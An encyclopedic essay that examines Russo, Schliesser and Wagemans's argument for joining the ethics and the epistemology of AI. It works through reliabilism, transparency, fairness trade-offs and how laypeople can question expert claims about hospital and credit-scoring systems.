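# Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans on connecting the ethics and epistemology of AI

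## The paper and the separation it criticises

Federica Russo, Eric Schliesser and Jean Wagemans argue in *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* (2024) that the question of whether people have good reason to believe an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output belongs together with the question of whether using the system is ethically acceptable. They think designers, users and critics should ask both questions at every stage, from the first design decisions to everyday use. They call their framework "epistemology-cum-ethics" (*cum* is Latin for "with") to signal that neither half outranks the other.

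The three work in different fields. Russo is a philosopher of science and technology. John Symons, introducing Russo on the Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics Podcast, said that Russo's research centres on epistemology, methodology and normative questions. Schliesser is a political philosopher, a field that bears on who suffers when a system goes wrong and who gets a say in it. Wagemans works in argumentation theory, the study of how people support claims and how others can test that support.

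All three worked at the University of Amsterdam when its Human(e) AI programme, which supports research on the societal consequences of AI, gave them a seed grant in its 2020–2021 round. The grant was for a project called "Towards an Epistemological and Ethical 'Explainable AI'". The university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) reported the award in *Federica Russo receives RPA Human(e) AI Grant*. The ILLC (2022) later advertised an online talk by Russo, under the paper's eventual title, for 10 February 2022. Russo and colleagues posted a first preprint on 16 April 2022 and a second version, by then accepted by the journal *AI & Society*, on 9 December. The journal published the article online in January 2023 and in its August 2024 print issue, so some later writers date it 2023 and others 2024.

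### Opacity, transparency and explainability

Epistemology is the study of knowledge and of what justifies belief. The epistemology of AI asks when people are justified in beliefs that rest on an AI system's output. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to help manage admissions. Suppose the model recommends a bed for one patient and none for another. The doctor on duty has to decide whether to believe the recommendation. Even staff who know what the model is for may be unable to explain why it gave different answers for these two patients.

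The problem is opacity. A process is opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is right, so it may be opaque to a nurse but not to an engineer. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* lists several sources of opacity: deliberate concealment, a lack of technical knowledge, and the size or complexity of a model. The article also adopts two narrower notions from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, which apply even to experts. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data, such as old patient records, produced the model's parameters, the numerical settings it uses in its calculations. Small changes in the data, or even in their order, can lead to different settings. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output, such as why a particular patient got a particular score.

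Roughly, a process is transparent if it is open to inspection, and a system is explainable if it is possible to tell someone why it produced a particular result. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* warns that researchers use both words in varying and sometimes contradictory ways. It separates two concerns that are often both described as transparency: whether people can understand why an algorithm reached a decision, and whether they know that anyone used AI at all. The second concern applies to a patient who never learns that a model scored the case, even if the model is simple enough to understand easily.

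### Two debates about one system

People who ask whether the admissions model is ethically acceptable usually want to know whether it treats patients fairly and who answers for its mistakes. They often try to find out by auditing the finished product. *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025) defines an AI audit as an investigation of an algorithm against existing regulations and known harms, and presents it as a way to connect principle and practice. An auditor at the hospital might compare admission rates across groups of patients and check the results against a list of principles. Wu, a researcher at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, argues that most ethics-based auditing starts from abstract principles meant to hold in every context and takes place after the system has been built.

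*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) examines how such audits work in practice, through interviews with 34 people in the field across seven countries. The audits they described follow the stages of a financial audit, but tend to lack robust involvement of the people affected, measures of success and reporting to outsiders. The study covers only the private sector, and interviews show what practitioners report rather than what audits achieve. Still, it is independent evidence that the people affected by a system seldom have much part in judging it.

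The other debate concerns belief. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* uses the example of a physician who believes that a model for predicting sepsis in intensive care is trustworthy, and who acts on that belief. The question is what would justify the belief. A philosopher can give much of the answer by discussing track records and test conditions, without considering who gets hurt.

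In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Dina Babushkina of the University of Twente gives the example of a system that tells dogs from wolves. It has a high reported success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. Someone who relies on it to decide whether to adopt an animal knows the success rate but doesn't know that the system is detecting snow. That person's evidence would have the same fault if the decision had no consequences.

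There are good reasons to keep the two debates apart, starting with the division of labour. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, distinguishes ethics *and* AI, ethics *in* AI and ethics *of* AI, and assigns each its own questions and expertise. A statistician who can test whether the model's scores match what happens to patients has no special competence in what a hospital owes them, and a moral philosopher may not understand the statistics. Audits also need something fixed to check. If the system is finished and the protocol is set, an auditor can repeat the check next year or run it at another hospital, and an auditor who took no part in the design is not judging their own work.

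The more philosophical reason is that accuracy and acceptability seem to be separate questions. A model might predict very well which patients will be expensive to treat, but it might still be wrong for a hospital to admit patients on that basis. Good intentions also don't make a false prediction true. Treating the goodness of an outcome as evidence for a score is wishful thinking, and separate assessments guard against it.

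I think this last point is right about a finished model's score on a fixed test, but much weaker when applied to the choices made before the test.

Grote and Buchholz examine the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its interpretability, and call it a prime example of the entanglement of ethics and epistemology in machine learning. When a hospital gives up some accuracy for a model its doctors can follow, it makes a decision about both knowledge and patients.

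### Mittelstadt and colleagues' map

A much-cited survey shows the separated approach at its most orderly. In *The ethics of algorithms* (2016), Mittelstadt and colleagues sorted the ethical problems of decision-making algorithms by how such algorithms operate. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, which adopts the scheme, quotes the starting point: algorithms turn data into evidence for a conclusion, the conclusion then triggers an action that may not be ethically neutral, and the complexity and partial autonomy of the work make it hard to apportion responsibility. The turning of data into evidence gives rise to three epistemic concerns, the action to two normative ones, and the problem of responsibility to a sixth, traceability, which belongs wholly to neither group. Applied to the hospital, the map looks like this:

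| Concern | Group | In the admissions case |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | Epistemic | The model relies on a correlation between postcode and recovery, and nobody knows whether a cause lies behind it. |
| Inscrutable evidence | Epistemic | Staff cannot trace how a patient's data led to the score. |
| Misguided evidence | Epistemic | Old records understate illness in one group, and the model reproduces the error. |
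| Unfair outcomes | Normative | One group gets fewer beds than its state of health warrants. |
| Transformative effects | Normative | Patients lose control over their own data, and ideas of privacy shift. |
| Traceability | Both | After a death, nobody can establish whether the designer, the vendor or the doctor is responsible. |

The map partly connects the two fields. Inconclusive evidence raises the question of whether the hospital may act on it, and inscrutable evidence makes it hard for patients to give meaningful consent to the use of their data. But Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that ethical evaluation "can also focus solely on the action itself", so a critic can call the distribution of beds unfair without reconsidering what the model's designers knew. The map has no link back from ethics to the standards for good evidence, and Pozzi and Durán (2024) centre their criticism on this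 omission in *From ethics to epistemology and back again*. Later surveys, including one by Morley and colleagues on healthcare, kept this way of dividing the subject.

### The complaint

Russo and colleagues start from the common hope that fair and just AI depends on understanding AI, on turning an opaque box into a glass one. They object that researchers treat transparency and explainability as topics for technical work and the philosophy of science, which leaves ethics and epistemology "largely disconnected" in the study of AI. Engineers and philosophers of science work out how to open the box and ethicists work out what fairness requires, but nobody is responsible for saying which values should guide how the box is opened.

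"Largely disconnected" is too strong a description of the literature. Pozzi and Durán, who also want to overcome the division between ethics and epistemology, cite a good deal of work that connects the two. Zarsky linked opacity to fairness, and De Laat linked it to accountability. Grote and Berens described how uncertainty about a medical model's output can lead to paternalism, weakened informed consent and defensive medicine. But these works all reason from a fault in knowledge to an ethical problem. Pozzi and Durán agree with Russo and colleagues that an analysis of how ethics influences the epistemology of machine learning is still lacking, and the complaint is correct if it is limited to that influence.

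The separation also concerns timing. Suppose a hospital's designers trained their model on past admission decisions, and an auditor later finds that patients from one district get too few beds. The auditor can recommend changing the cut-off score or withdrawing the model. But whether past admissions were sensible to imitate was a question for the design stage, before the auditor was involved. That question was epistemic, because past admissions may be poor evidence of who needed a bed, and also ethical, because a model trained on them may repeat past neglect. A post-hoc assessment, which checks a system's ethics only after it has been built, comes too late to settle either issue easily.

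Late assessment also suits a company that mainly wants to look responsible. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, observes that many technology firms publish ethics guidelines to "wash away" concerns about their policies.

The argument is compatible with audits. In the abstract of the April 2022 preprint, Russo and colleagues called accounts of post-hoc assessment "valuable" and described their own approach as a complement to them. Babushkina classes epistemology-cum-ethics as an applied framework for the design and audit of AI systems. The argument is also compatible with legislation and ethics training for engineers. A course can prepare designers to notice a question of value, and a law can oblige them to answer it, but someone still has to work out how the answer should affect the choice of data or model.

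### From output to process, and from experts to everyone concerned

Russo and colleagues propose a "double shift of focus" as the remedy. They first shift the object of trust from a system's output to the process behind it. The doctor can rarely check a single score, but the hospital can find out where the data came from, what the designers set the model to predict, how they tested it and who watches over it in use, even where inference opacity rules out any account of the individual score. Russo and colleagues build here on computational reliabilism, the view that a belief based on a computed result is justified if a reliable process produced it. The shift also matters for ethics, because at each stage of the process people can raise questions of value while there is still time to act on the answers.

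Second, Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans move from assessment by experts to assessment in which non-experts can take part. A nurse or a patients' representative cannot audit code, but may know things about the ward that the designers do not, and has reason to ask why they should trust the designers about the rest. This part of the framework draws on argumentation theory, particularly work on how to question an expert's authority.

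The wording of this second demand changed between the preprint and the published article. In the April 2022 preprint, Russo and colleagues wanted every salient actor to consider values at each stage. In the published abstract, they want people to consider values at each stage and the values to be "inspectable by every salient actor involved at any moment". The nurse and the patient no longer have to deliberate at every step, but the designers have to do more to keep each choice open to inspection. This fits the published version's focus on how designers can create the conditions for values to enter the whole process. Patients can inspect the system and object to it, but the people who build it still determine much of what patients can see.

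## Trusting the process: reliability, transparency and values

Moving trust from the output to the process only helps if there is a reason to believe the results of a good process. Russo and colleagues looked for that reason in the philosophy of computer simulation, where opacity was already a problem before machine learning. A simulation of an epidemic has more steps than anyone could check, so scientists could never believe its results if they had to check every step first.

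### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, therefore looked for justification outside the computation. They started from process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. One good cup from it makes the next good cup more likely, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. The version for simulations is:

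*If S believes p at time t as a result of m, then S is justified in believing p at t.*

Here S is a person, p is any claim about the simulation's results that can be true or false, and m is a reliable computer simulation. In the hospital example, S is the doctor on duty, p is the claim that a certain patient needs a bed, and m is the admissions model, provided it is reliable.

Goldman's theory requires the process to be reliable, but it doesn't require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek accept this for someone who merely believes the result, but they expect a researcher who vouches for the process to give reasons. Their example is Schelling's model of segregation, which needs a random starting distribution. If the random-number generator is faulty, the results deserve no trust, even if the rest of the program is sound. So each thing that supports reliability needs support of its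 own, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans name four sources of reliability. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the software correctly solves the equations of the mathematical model, and validation checks that the model represents the world well enough for its intended use. Both are necessary because a program can correctly solve the equations of an inadequate model.

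Robustness analysis tests whether differently built models agree. *Grounds for trust* cites a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and their contacts, the other of populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The population model put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher because it lacked the detailed structure of contacts. The agreement on timing is evidence that the predicted peak did not result from either model's simplifications. Agreement is much weaker evidence when models share a fault. Ten admissions models trained on the same past decisions could agree on every patient and all repeat the same neglect.

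The other two sources are a technique's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider expertise a rather weak source because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic, but they give it more weight in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. Experts also decide which models are different enough for their agreement to count, so the stronger source based on agreement between models depends partly on expert judgement.

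### Why a success rate is not enough

An engineer can't check a trained network against equations written down in advance, because there are none. Durán (2026), in *Beyond transparency*, restates the theory to cover machine learning. In this version, a person is justified in believing an output "if and only if" a reliable algorithm produced it. An open-ended family of "reliability indicators" replaces the four sources. These indicators are of three types. Some concern technical performance, such as error rates and the handling of data. Others concern scientific practice, meaning how well the algorithm builds in the concepts and theories of its field. The rest are social and include debate, replication and whether scientists and the public accept or reject the algorithm. Values are already part of this account, both among the things designers build into an algorithm and among the goals by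 which communities judge it.

Durán uses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to show why technical performance is not enough. The network sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals and scored 0.9540 on a standard measure. Durán reads this as being right about 95% of the time, though strictly it is the chance that the network ranks a random face from one class above a random face from the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so overfitting did not explain the original result. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". But criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network contained no concept of it beyond the labels, so its success on the photographs gave nobody a good reason to believe that a stranger was a criminal.

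Paul Humphreys, whose work on opacity prompted much of this debate, raised a different objection. He held that a single error can be serious enough to make people stop judging a system reliable, even though the error hardly changes its success rate. For example, a face-recognition system that has nearly always picked out the right suspect might place an innocent person at a crime scene.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts the challenge and answers it case by case:

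- An error may be a random fault. If independent runs under similar conditions repeat it, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation.
- Conditions may have changed, as when people began to wear surgical masks. Users should then suspend their trust in the system for masked faces until someone restores the old conditions or adapts the system.
- People may have relied on the wrong indicator, such as bare accuracy in the case of the "criminal" faces. They must give it up once a better one is available.
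- An indicator may be missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a patient because prescriptions for the patient's pets were under the owner's name. Durán relies here on scrutiny by the relevant community, which can override the technical indicators.

The answer about changed conditions is the most convincing, since we trust our eyesight on a clear day without trusting it in fog. Rerunning the program helps less, because many trained models give the same wrong answer to the same input every time. Some failures also make a second run impossible. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because software from Ariane 4 converted a velocity reading to a number format too small to hold it. Durán concedes that dismissing this as bad luck would be wrong, and treats it as a case of a wrong indicator.

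Durán leaves it to the relevant community to recognise "serious" errors and denies that moral features necessarily define them, but does not explain what makes an error serious. Mistaking an innocent person for a culprit and mistaking a husky for a wolf are both misclassifications, and it is hard to say why only the first is egregious without mentioning what happens to the person.

### The clause on harm

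In slides for a talk on the paper, Russo and colleagues bring such consequences into computational reliabilism by adding a clause about harm. In outline, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process that does no foreseeable, asymmetric harm to vulnerable populations. Harm is asymmetric when it falls more heavily on some groups than on others. The amended view can be called ethical computational reliabilism.

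The published paper gives this idea less prominence. The abstract of the April 2022 preprint of *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* names computational reliabilism as a foundation and raises the question of how to model harm to "intersectionally vulnerable populations", people whose disadvantages overlap. The abstract of the accepted version omits both the question and the theory's name, and mentions vulnerabilities only among the considerations that designers should incorporate at critical stages. Pozzi and Durán also note that the published article distinguishes epistemic aspects, such as explainability, from normative ones, such as fairness. That distinction fits badly with a definition that makes harm a condition of justified belief.

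The clause also has a logical weakness, because an "if … then" definition states only a sufficient condition. A belief formed by a process that breaks the clause falls outside the definition, but it may still be justified in some other way, for instance under the original theory, which requires only reliability. To make harm defeat justification, Russo and colleagues would need the "only if" of Durán's later version. But that would be too strong, because a doctor with excellent evidence about one patient would no longer be justified in believing what it shows if the model harmed other patients elsewhere.

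An invented example helps show what the paper gets right. A model scores 10,000 patients in two groups. It correctly scores 97% of the 9,000 patients in the larger group and 77% of the 1,000 in the smaller. That makes 8,730 and 770 correct scores, a total of 9,500, and the vendor truthfully advertises 95% accuracy. The smaller group has a tenth of the patients but 230 of the 500 errors.

Much of this defect concerns knowledge alone. A doctor who is 95% confident in the score of a patient from the smaller group is overconfident, because the success rate for such patients is 77%. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. The same belief results from both "the model" and "the model applied to this group", which have different success rates. Ordinary reliabilism can deal with the doctor's mistake once someone specifies the relevant range of cases. Durán already holds that an algorithm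 may be only locally reliable, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

However, someone has to decide which groups to compare. Analysts could divide 10,000 patients by postcode, blood type or month of birth, and nearly every division would show some difference in accuracy. Concern about who is vulnerable to harm is a good reason to look at one division before another. Here ethics affects the search for knowledge without changing what makes a belief justified.

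Now suppose that better data make the model right about 95% of patients in each group, with the same mix of wrongful refusals and wrongful admissions. The doctor has equally good reason to believe both groups' scores. But the smaller group lives in a district with no other hospital, so its patients are far more likely to die if they are wrongly turned away. The harm is still asymmetric and foreseeable, but the hospital would now have to address it by changing how it uses the predictions rather than by improving them. It could keep beds in reserve, or have a second doctor review every refusal from that district.

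Russo and colleagues could reply with the argument from inductive risk, which the preprint draws on. According to that argument, how much evidence we need before accepting a hypothesis depends partly on how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. If refusals are deadlier in one district, a 95% chance that the score is right may be too low to justify refusing a bed there. This is a good argument about when the doctor may act on the score, but the chance is still 95%, and a doctor who believes only that has made no mistake.

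### Transparency of what, and for whom?

Computational reliabilism doesn't require anyone to see inside the model, and Durán presents it as an alternative to transparency. Russo and colleagues still want a glass box. The two aims are compatible because people need to see much of the process to find out whether it is reliable. A hospital cannot know that the developers tested the model on suitable patients unless it can see the test records.

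The preprint's account of transparency drew on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data.

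A person can have one kind of transparency without the others. A doctor may know in outline how the admissions model weighs age against blood pressure but not how the code does it. An engineer may know every line of the code but not that a faulty connection sent the model blank laboratory results during one run. The Ariane 5 failure shows why run transparency matters, since the reused code had worked on Ariane 4 but failed at the new rocket's velocities.

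In their talk, Russo and colleagues also ask "transparency for whom?", because they define opacity relative to a person. Publishing the source code gives structural transparency to programmers but almost nothing to patients, so who can inspect a process depends on more than publication.

Even complete access to the model would leave some questions unanswered. Wu and Zhang could say which facial measurements drove their network's classifications, but this gave them no reason to think the categories made sense. To find the fault, a critic has to examine choices made before the network was built, including what to predict.

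### Validation at every stage

The published article lists "Holistic Model Validation" among its keywords. Ordinary validation compares a model's results with data, while holistic model validation assesses every step of building and using the model, including the choices that determined which data would count. Justin Biddle's work on tools that predict reoffending helps locate those choices. Grote and Buchholz summarise his list in *Shaking up the dogma*. It runs from stating the problem to using the system, and it applies easily to hospitals.

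The designers first have to turn a vague aim into something a model can predict. "Needs a bed" could mean that doctors admitted similar patients in the past, or that the patient will probably deteriorate at home. Concepts that look purely medical involve a similar choice. Durán notes that a programmer can easily define health by statistical norms, but a community that regards blood transfusion as harmful will consider a member who has had one unhealthy.

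Then they choose data. Records from the smaller group may be few and expensive to collect, so the budget affects whose scores will be accurate. When they choose the type of model, they again face the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Technical settings also leave room for judgement. Durán cites an experiment by van Rijn and Hutter in which the final performance of deep-learning models varied with how different researchers chose and tuned the settings.

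Testing a system requires a measure of success, and choosing one involves judging how much each kind of error matters. Overall accuracy counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful admission as equally bad, and it can be high even when results for a small group are poor. A designer who reports accuracy by group, or counts wrongful refusals double, judges these errors differently. The choice of display also involves values, because showing the doctor a probability with its margin of error encourages more thought than showing only "refuse", which encourages obedience. Once the system is in use, the hospital has to decide how often to recheck it, which results would make the hospital stop using it, and how much to tell patients.

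Some of these decisions are more technical than others, and engineers would soon stop listening to an assessor who raised a serious moral question about every setting. The case for holistic validation is strongest for the choice of target, data and measure of success, because later tests that rely on the same choices cannot reveal a mistake in them. For example, a model that perfectly predicts past admissions will pass any test against past admissions, even if they were the wrong target.

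### Fairness against accuracy

The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth also want ethics to be part of the design. In *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), they propose to define fairness precisely, build it into the algorithm as a constraint and measure how much accuracy is lost. This produces a curve of the best available compromises, on which any gain in fairness means a loss of accuracy. They think scientific methods can produce the curve, but people have to choose a point on it. Russo and colleagues object to treating values as something designers trade against accuracy. They regard values as design choices that shape the model from the start, including what its accuracy measures.

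Whether this removes the trade-off depends on how a trade-off is defined. Grote and Buchholz give two necessary conditions: the two aims cannot both be satisfied, and the choice must be hard, with each option better than the other in some relevant respect. In the invented hospital, the conflict could be real or only apparent. Suppose the developers collect more records from the smaller group and raise its accuracy from 77% to 90%, while the larger group stays at 97%. Overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96.3%. Fairness and accuracy both improve, and the apparent conflict came from poor data.

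But suppose no more records exist, and raising the smaller group's accuracy to 90% requires lowering the larger group's to 94%. The smaller group then has 130 fewer errors and the larger group 270 more, and overall accuracy drops to 93.6%. Both conditions hold. Calling the decision a design choice makes it clear who is responsible for it, but some patients are still worse off.

Grote and Buchholz think that more of these conflicts will dissolve than most philosophers expect. They cite Beigang's work on equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, and predictive parity, which requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in each group. The received view was that a model could not satisfy both standards of fairness. Beigang used causal inference to modify them so that they are always compatible. This is progress, though the original standards still conflict.

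Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans argue that designers can resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability on epistemic grounds if they specify the model's domain and purpose well. Much depends on that condition, because choosing a purpose can require a value judgement. A hospital that aims to save the most lives will judge models differently from one that aims to give every district an equal chance of a bed, and facts about prediction can't settle which aim it should have. In such cases Russo and colleagues are right that values come in before any trade-off curve is drawn, though Kearns and Roth are also right that a trade-off may remain once the purpose and the data are fixed.

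## How experts and non-experts can question an AI system

Even if a hospital opens its whole process to inspection, most patients may be unable to inspect it. A patient who wants to know whether the admissions model is any good must ask somebody and then decide how far to believe the answer. Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans use argumentation theory to address this problem.

### The argument from expert opinion

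In their talk on the paper, Russo and colleagues give the simplest form of the argument as "p is true, because p is said by expert E". In the hospital, p might be the claim that a patient can safely go home, and E the doctor on duty. The argument has an unstated premise that E's saying p is a sign that p is true. A listener can doubt that E is an expert or that E said p. A listener who accepts both can still doubt that E's word is reliable in this case, for instance because the model's vendor pays E.

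Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats the appeal to authority as reasonable but defeasible, meaning it can hold for now but fail given new information. Logic textbooks used to list it as a fallacy. Walton attaches six critical questions to it. How credible is the expert? Does the expert's field cover the claim? What exactly did the expert assert? Is the expert personally reliable? Do other experts agree? Does the assertion rest on evidence?

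A bad answer to one of these questions removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Walton illustrates this with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, so we take it to be red, and then we learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, if we learn that a doctor has an undisclosed stake in the vendor, the doctor's word is no longer a reason to believe the claim, though the claim may still be true.

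The talk uses a shorter list:

- Is E an expert on p?
- Did E say p?
- Do other experts agree?
- Are other interests at play?

Walton treats bias as a sub-question about the expert's credibility. A separate question about interests suits AI, because the people who vouch for a system have often built it or sell it. The shorter list leaves out Walton's question about evidence. A statistician would want that question included, though few patients could judge the evidence if they got it.

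In Walton's account, some critical questions defeat the argument as soon as someone asks them, while others do so only if the questioner brings evidence. If the question about interests requires evidence, a patient cannot back it up, because the relevant contracts are in the hospital's files. *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* demands inspectable values, which moves some of the burden of providing evidence onto the people who hold the files. Walton also warns of a halo effect. People tend to give experts too much credit, and a layperson who questions one can look presumptuous, but a standard list of questions makes asking easier.

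### Four conversations

Russo and colleagues go through four simplified conversations in the talk. Two parties are in epistemic symmetry if both have the relevant technical expertise, and in epistemic asymmetry if only one does.

In the symmetrical case, one expert questions another. Suppose the hospital's statistician asks the vendor's engineer why anyone should believe the admissions model. The engineer can give error rates for each group of patients and describe the training data, and the statistician can ask for the records and rerun the tests. They can go through every step of holistic model validation. The engineer's character hardly matters, because the statistician takes little on the engineer's word.

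A patient who asks a doctor the same question may also get a technical answer, such as that the model did well on a validation set of patients from three other hospitals. This may be true, but the patient can't check it. The patient can notice whether the doctor answers readily, or take the answer to a second doctor. Beyond that, the patient has to trust both the original claim and the new claims offered to support it.

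The doctor could instead appeal to standards, replying that the hospital tests such models under a recognised protocol, that an outside body reviews the results each year, and that staff are bound by a code of conduct. The patient can check more of these institutional guarantees, although they don't show how accurate the model is. Without knowing any statistics, the patient can find out whether the outside body exists, who pays for it, and whether it has ever rejected a model.

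In the last conversation, a bank employee tells an applicant that the bank has refused a loan based on an automated assessment. When the applicant asks why, the employee can repeat the result, point to the bank's rules, and perhaps name a few factors that counted against the applicant. The applicant can check whether the personal data are correct and whether the bank allows an appeal. This is the hardest of the four cases because the employee is also a layperson who probably doesn't understand the model, and no expert is present.

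### The four questions at the bank

The applicant must first find E, the expert, because the employee is only passing on a result and is not an expert on credit risk. Some banks do have experts who handle applications. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes human risk analysts who review a loan application individually and make the final decision when the automated system gives a yellow signal, meaning an ambiguous recommendation. An applicant whose case went to an analyst can ask for that analyst's reasons, but if the system gave a clear negative result, there may be no expert to ask.

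The question "Did E say p?" is very useful at the bank. Suppose the model gives the applicant an 8% chance of defaulting, and the bank refuses everyone above 6%. The model's result is the 8%. The refusal follows from the cut-off, which the bank's managers chose. An employee who says that the system refused the loan confuses the two. An applicant who separates them can ask who set the cut-off and why, without knowing anything about machine learning.

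To find out whether other experts agree, the applicant could try another bank. A second refusal is little evidence that they do if both banks buy their scores from the same company. If the second bank offers a loan, the experts disagree, and the applicant has no obvious way to tell who is right. Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle such disagreements. That seems right when the question is whose model is better, but this question matters less to the applicant, who can take the loan without answering it.

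A bank's commercial interests also affect its lending decisions. If it loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one, it has a business reason to refuse many applicants who would have repaid. FEBEA (2023), a European federation of ethical banks, worries that financial technology firms, which feed thousands of data points into their analyses, may penalise people who own older smartphones or who apply in a language other than their first. An applicant can ask about these interests and data without being able to read code.

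### Values as indirect evidence

Non-experts often learn more by asking about people and institutions than by asking about performance. Russo and colleagues base an inference on this, which Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor restate in *Responsible AI for Research*. People without technical expertise can hardly verify a process directly, so they have to rely on axiological considerations, or considerations about values. They can ask whether the designers worked with care and whether the incentives and values of the institutions involved favour reliability. Good answers indirectly support the belief that the process is reliable. Mussgnug and colleagues add in a footnote that technical experts often find direct assessment hard too, so the statistician in the first conversation may need the same inference.

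The applicant can't tell whether the bank's process is reliable, but may know that the bank publishes its error rates and pays for outside checks, for example. Organisations that behave like this tend to have more reliable processes than others, so the applicant can infer that the bank's process is more likely to be reliable than they previously had reason to think.

This links ethics to knowledge more soundly than the clause on harm does, because it doesn't change the standard for justified belief. Values serve as evidence, just as a builder's reputation is evidence about the quality of a roof. People also judge experts this way in practice. Walton reports a study by Haynes and colleagues (2013), who interviewed Australian civil servants, ministers and ministerial advisers about how they find researchers to consult. The interviewees looked for competence, integrity and benevolence, the last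 two of which concern character and commitment.

But the interviewees counted researchers as benevolent if they were committed to the "policy reform agenda". A minister who chooses experts partly for sharing the government's aims will tend to hear that the aims are sound. A loan applicant could make the same mistake by trusting a bank for its friendly staff and green branding. A habit of publishing errors is evidence of reliability, but some values only make us like someone.

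### When a badge is empty

The inference can fail at its third step. Any bank can write a code of conduct, even if only for the ethics washing that van Maanen describes. If careless banks display the same badge as careful ones, the badge doesn't help people tell them apart.

The strength of a badge as evidence depends on how much more often reliable processes have it than unreliable ones. Suppose half of all lenders have a reliable process. If 90% of the reliable lenders and 80% of the unreliable ones hold a badge, seeing it raises the probability that a lender's process is reliable from 50% to only about 53%. If a stricter body gives its badge to 60% of the reliable lenders and 10% of the unreliable ones, the probability rises to about 86%. The stricter badge is much better evidence, even though many reliable lenders don't have it. So a patient or applicant should ask who has failed the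 test or lost the badge.

A sincere badge can also be about something other than the AI tool. FEBEA, whose members are banks with social aims, warns that AI-based tools are often not transparent and that it is a problem when rejected clients don't know the reasons. A bank's reputation for ethical lending is evidence about where it puts its money, but only weak evidence about its scoring tool, because the bank may deserve that reputation and still buy a tool that its own staff can't explain.

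Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans themselves have doubts about asking for more institutionalisation, with good reason. A new certifying body needs experts to run it, and the applicant then has to ask those experts the four questions. A bank that has passed a review may also stop looking for faults that the review doesn't cover. Institutions make the questions easier to answer only if outsiders can see how the institutions work and whom they have turned away.

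*Institutionalizing Explainability*, a paper on AI-based credit scoring, offers one design that addresses the bank case. It proposes treating explanations as a public good and setting up an intermediary between consumers and scoring companies. The intermediary could compare thousands of credit refusals, which no single applicant can do.

### Trust under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the largest institutional guarantee now being introduced. It regulates AI systems according to risk and classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to document them, make human oversight possible and meet accuracy requirements. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, including credit scoring, and to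 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The EU presents its rules as a way to foster "trustworthy AI". In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (2025), Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, including Russo, find this language misleading. They argue that trust in the full sense is a relation between people. We can extend it to a machine by analogy, but we are then trusting the process behind the machine and the people who organised it, a network that includes designers, producers and regulators. Calling the machine trustworthy shifts responsibility away from those who develop and use it. Citing Laux and colleagues, they add that it also serves a commercial purpose, because people who trust AI will use it more.

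Caltagirone and colleagues conclude that new regulation should address the problems posed by AI's reliability, not how to enhance trust in AI models. This is good advice, because a regulator that wants reliability has to look at error rates, whereas one that wants more trust will be satisfied when applicants stop complaining. A drawback of the network view is that if trust belongs to everyone involved, an applicant may find that nobody in particular is accountable. Caltagirone and colleagues concede that their account does not by itself settle who is legally responsible for a system's outputs.

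### Deferring to AI as to an expert

Russo and colleagues simplify the conversations in two ways. First, they treat expertise as all or nothing, although a doctor is an expert on sepsis but a layperson on neural networks, and a patient with a long illness has expertise from experience that the doctor lacks. Second, they always make E a human being, though other philosophers have asked whether the AI system could take E's place.

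Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, comes close to saying that people can trust an AI system without understanding how it works. People already defer to experts whose reasoning they don't follow. They leave their homes when a meteorologist forecasts a hurricane, and they accept treatment on a doctor's advice. Ross argues that they are right to do so because institutions check who counts as an expert and can take away a doctor's licence. On this view, people want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, so an AI system can remain opaque if a certifying body can establish its trustworthiness in some other way.

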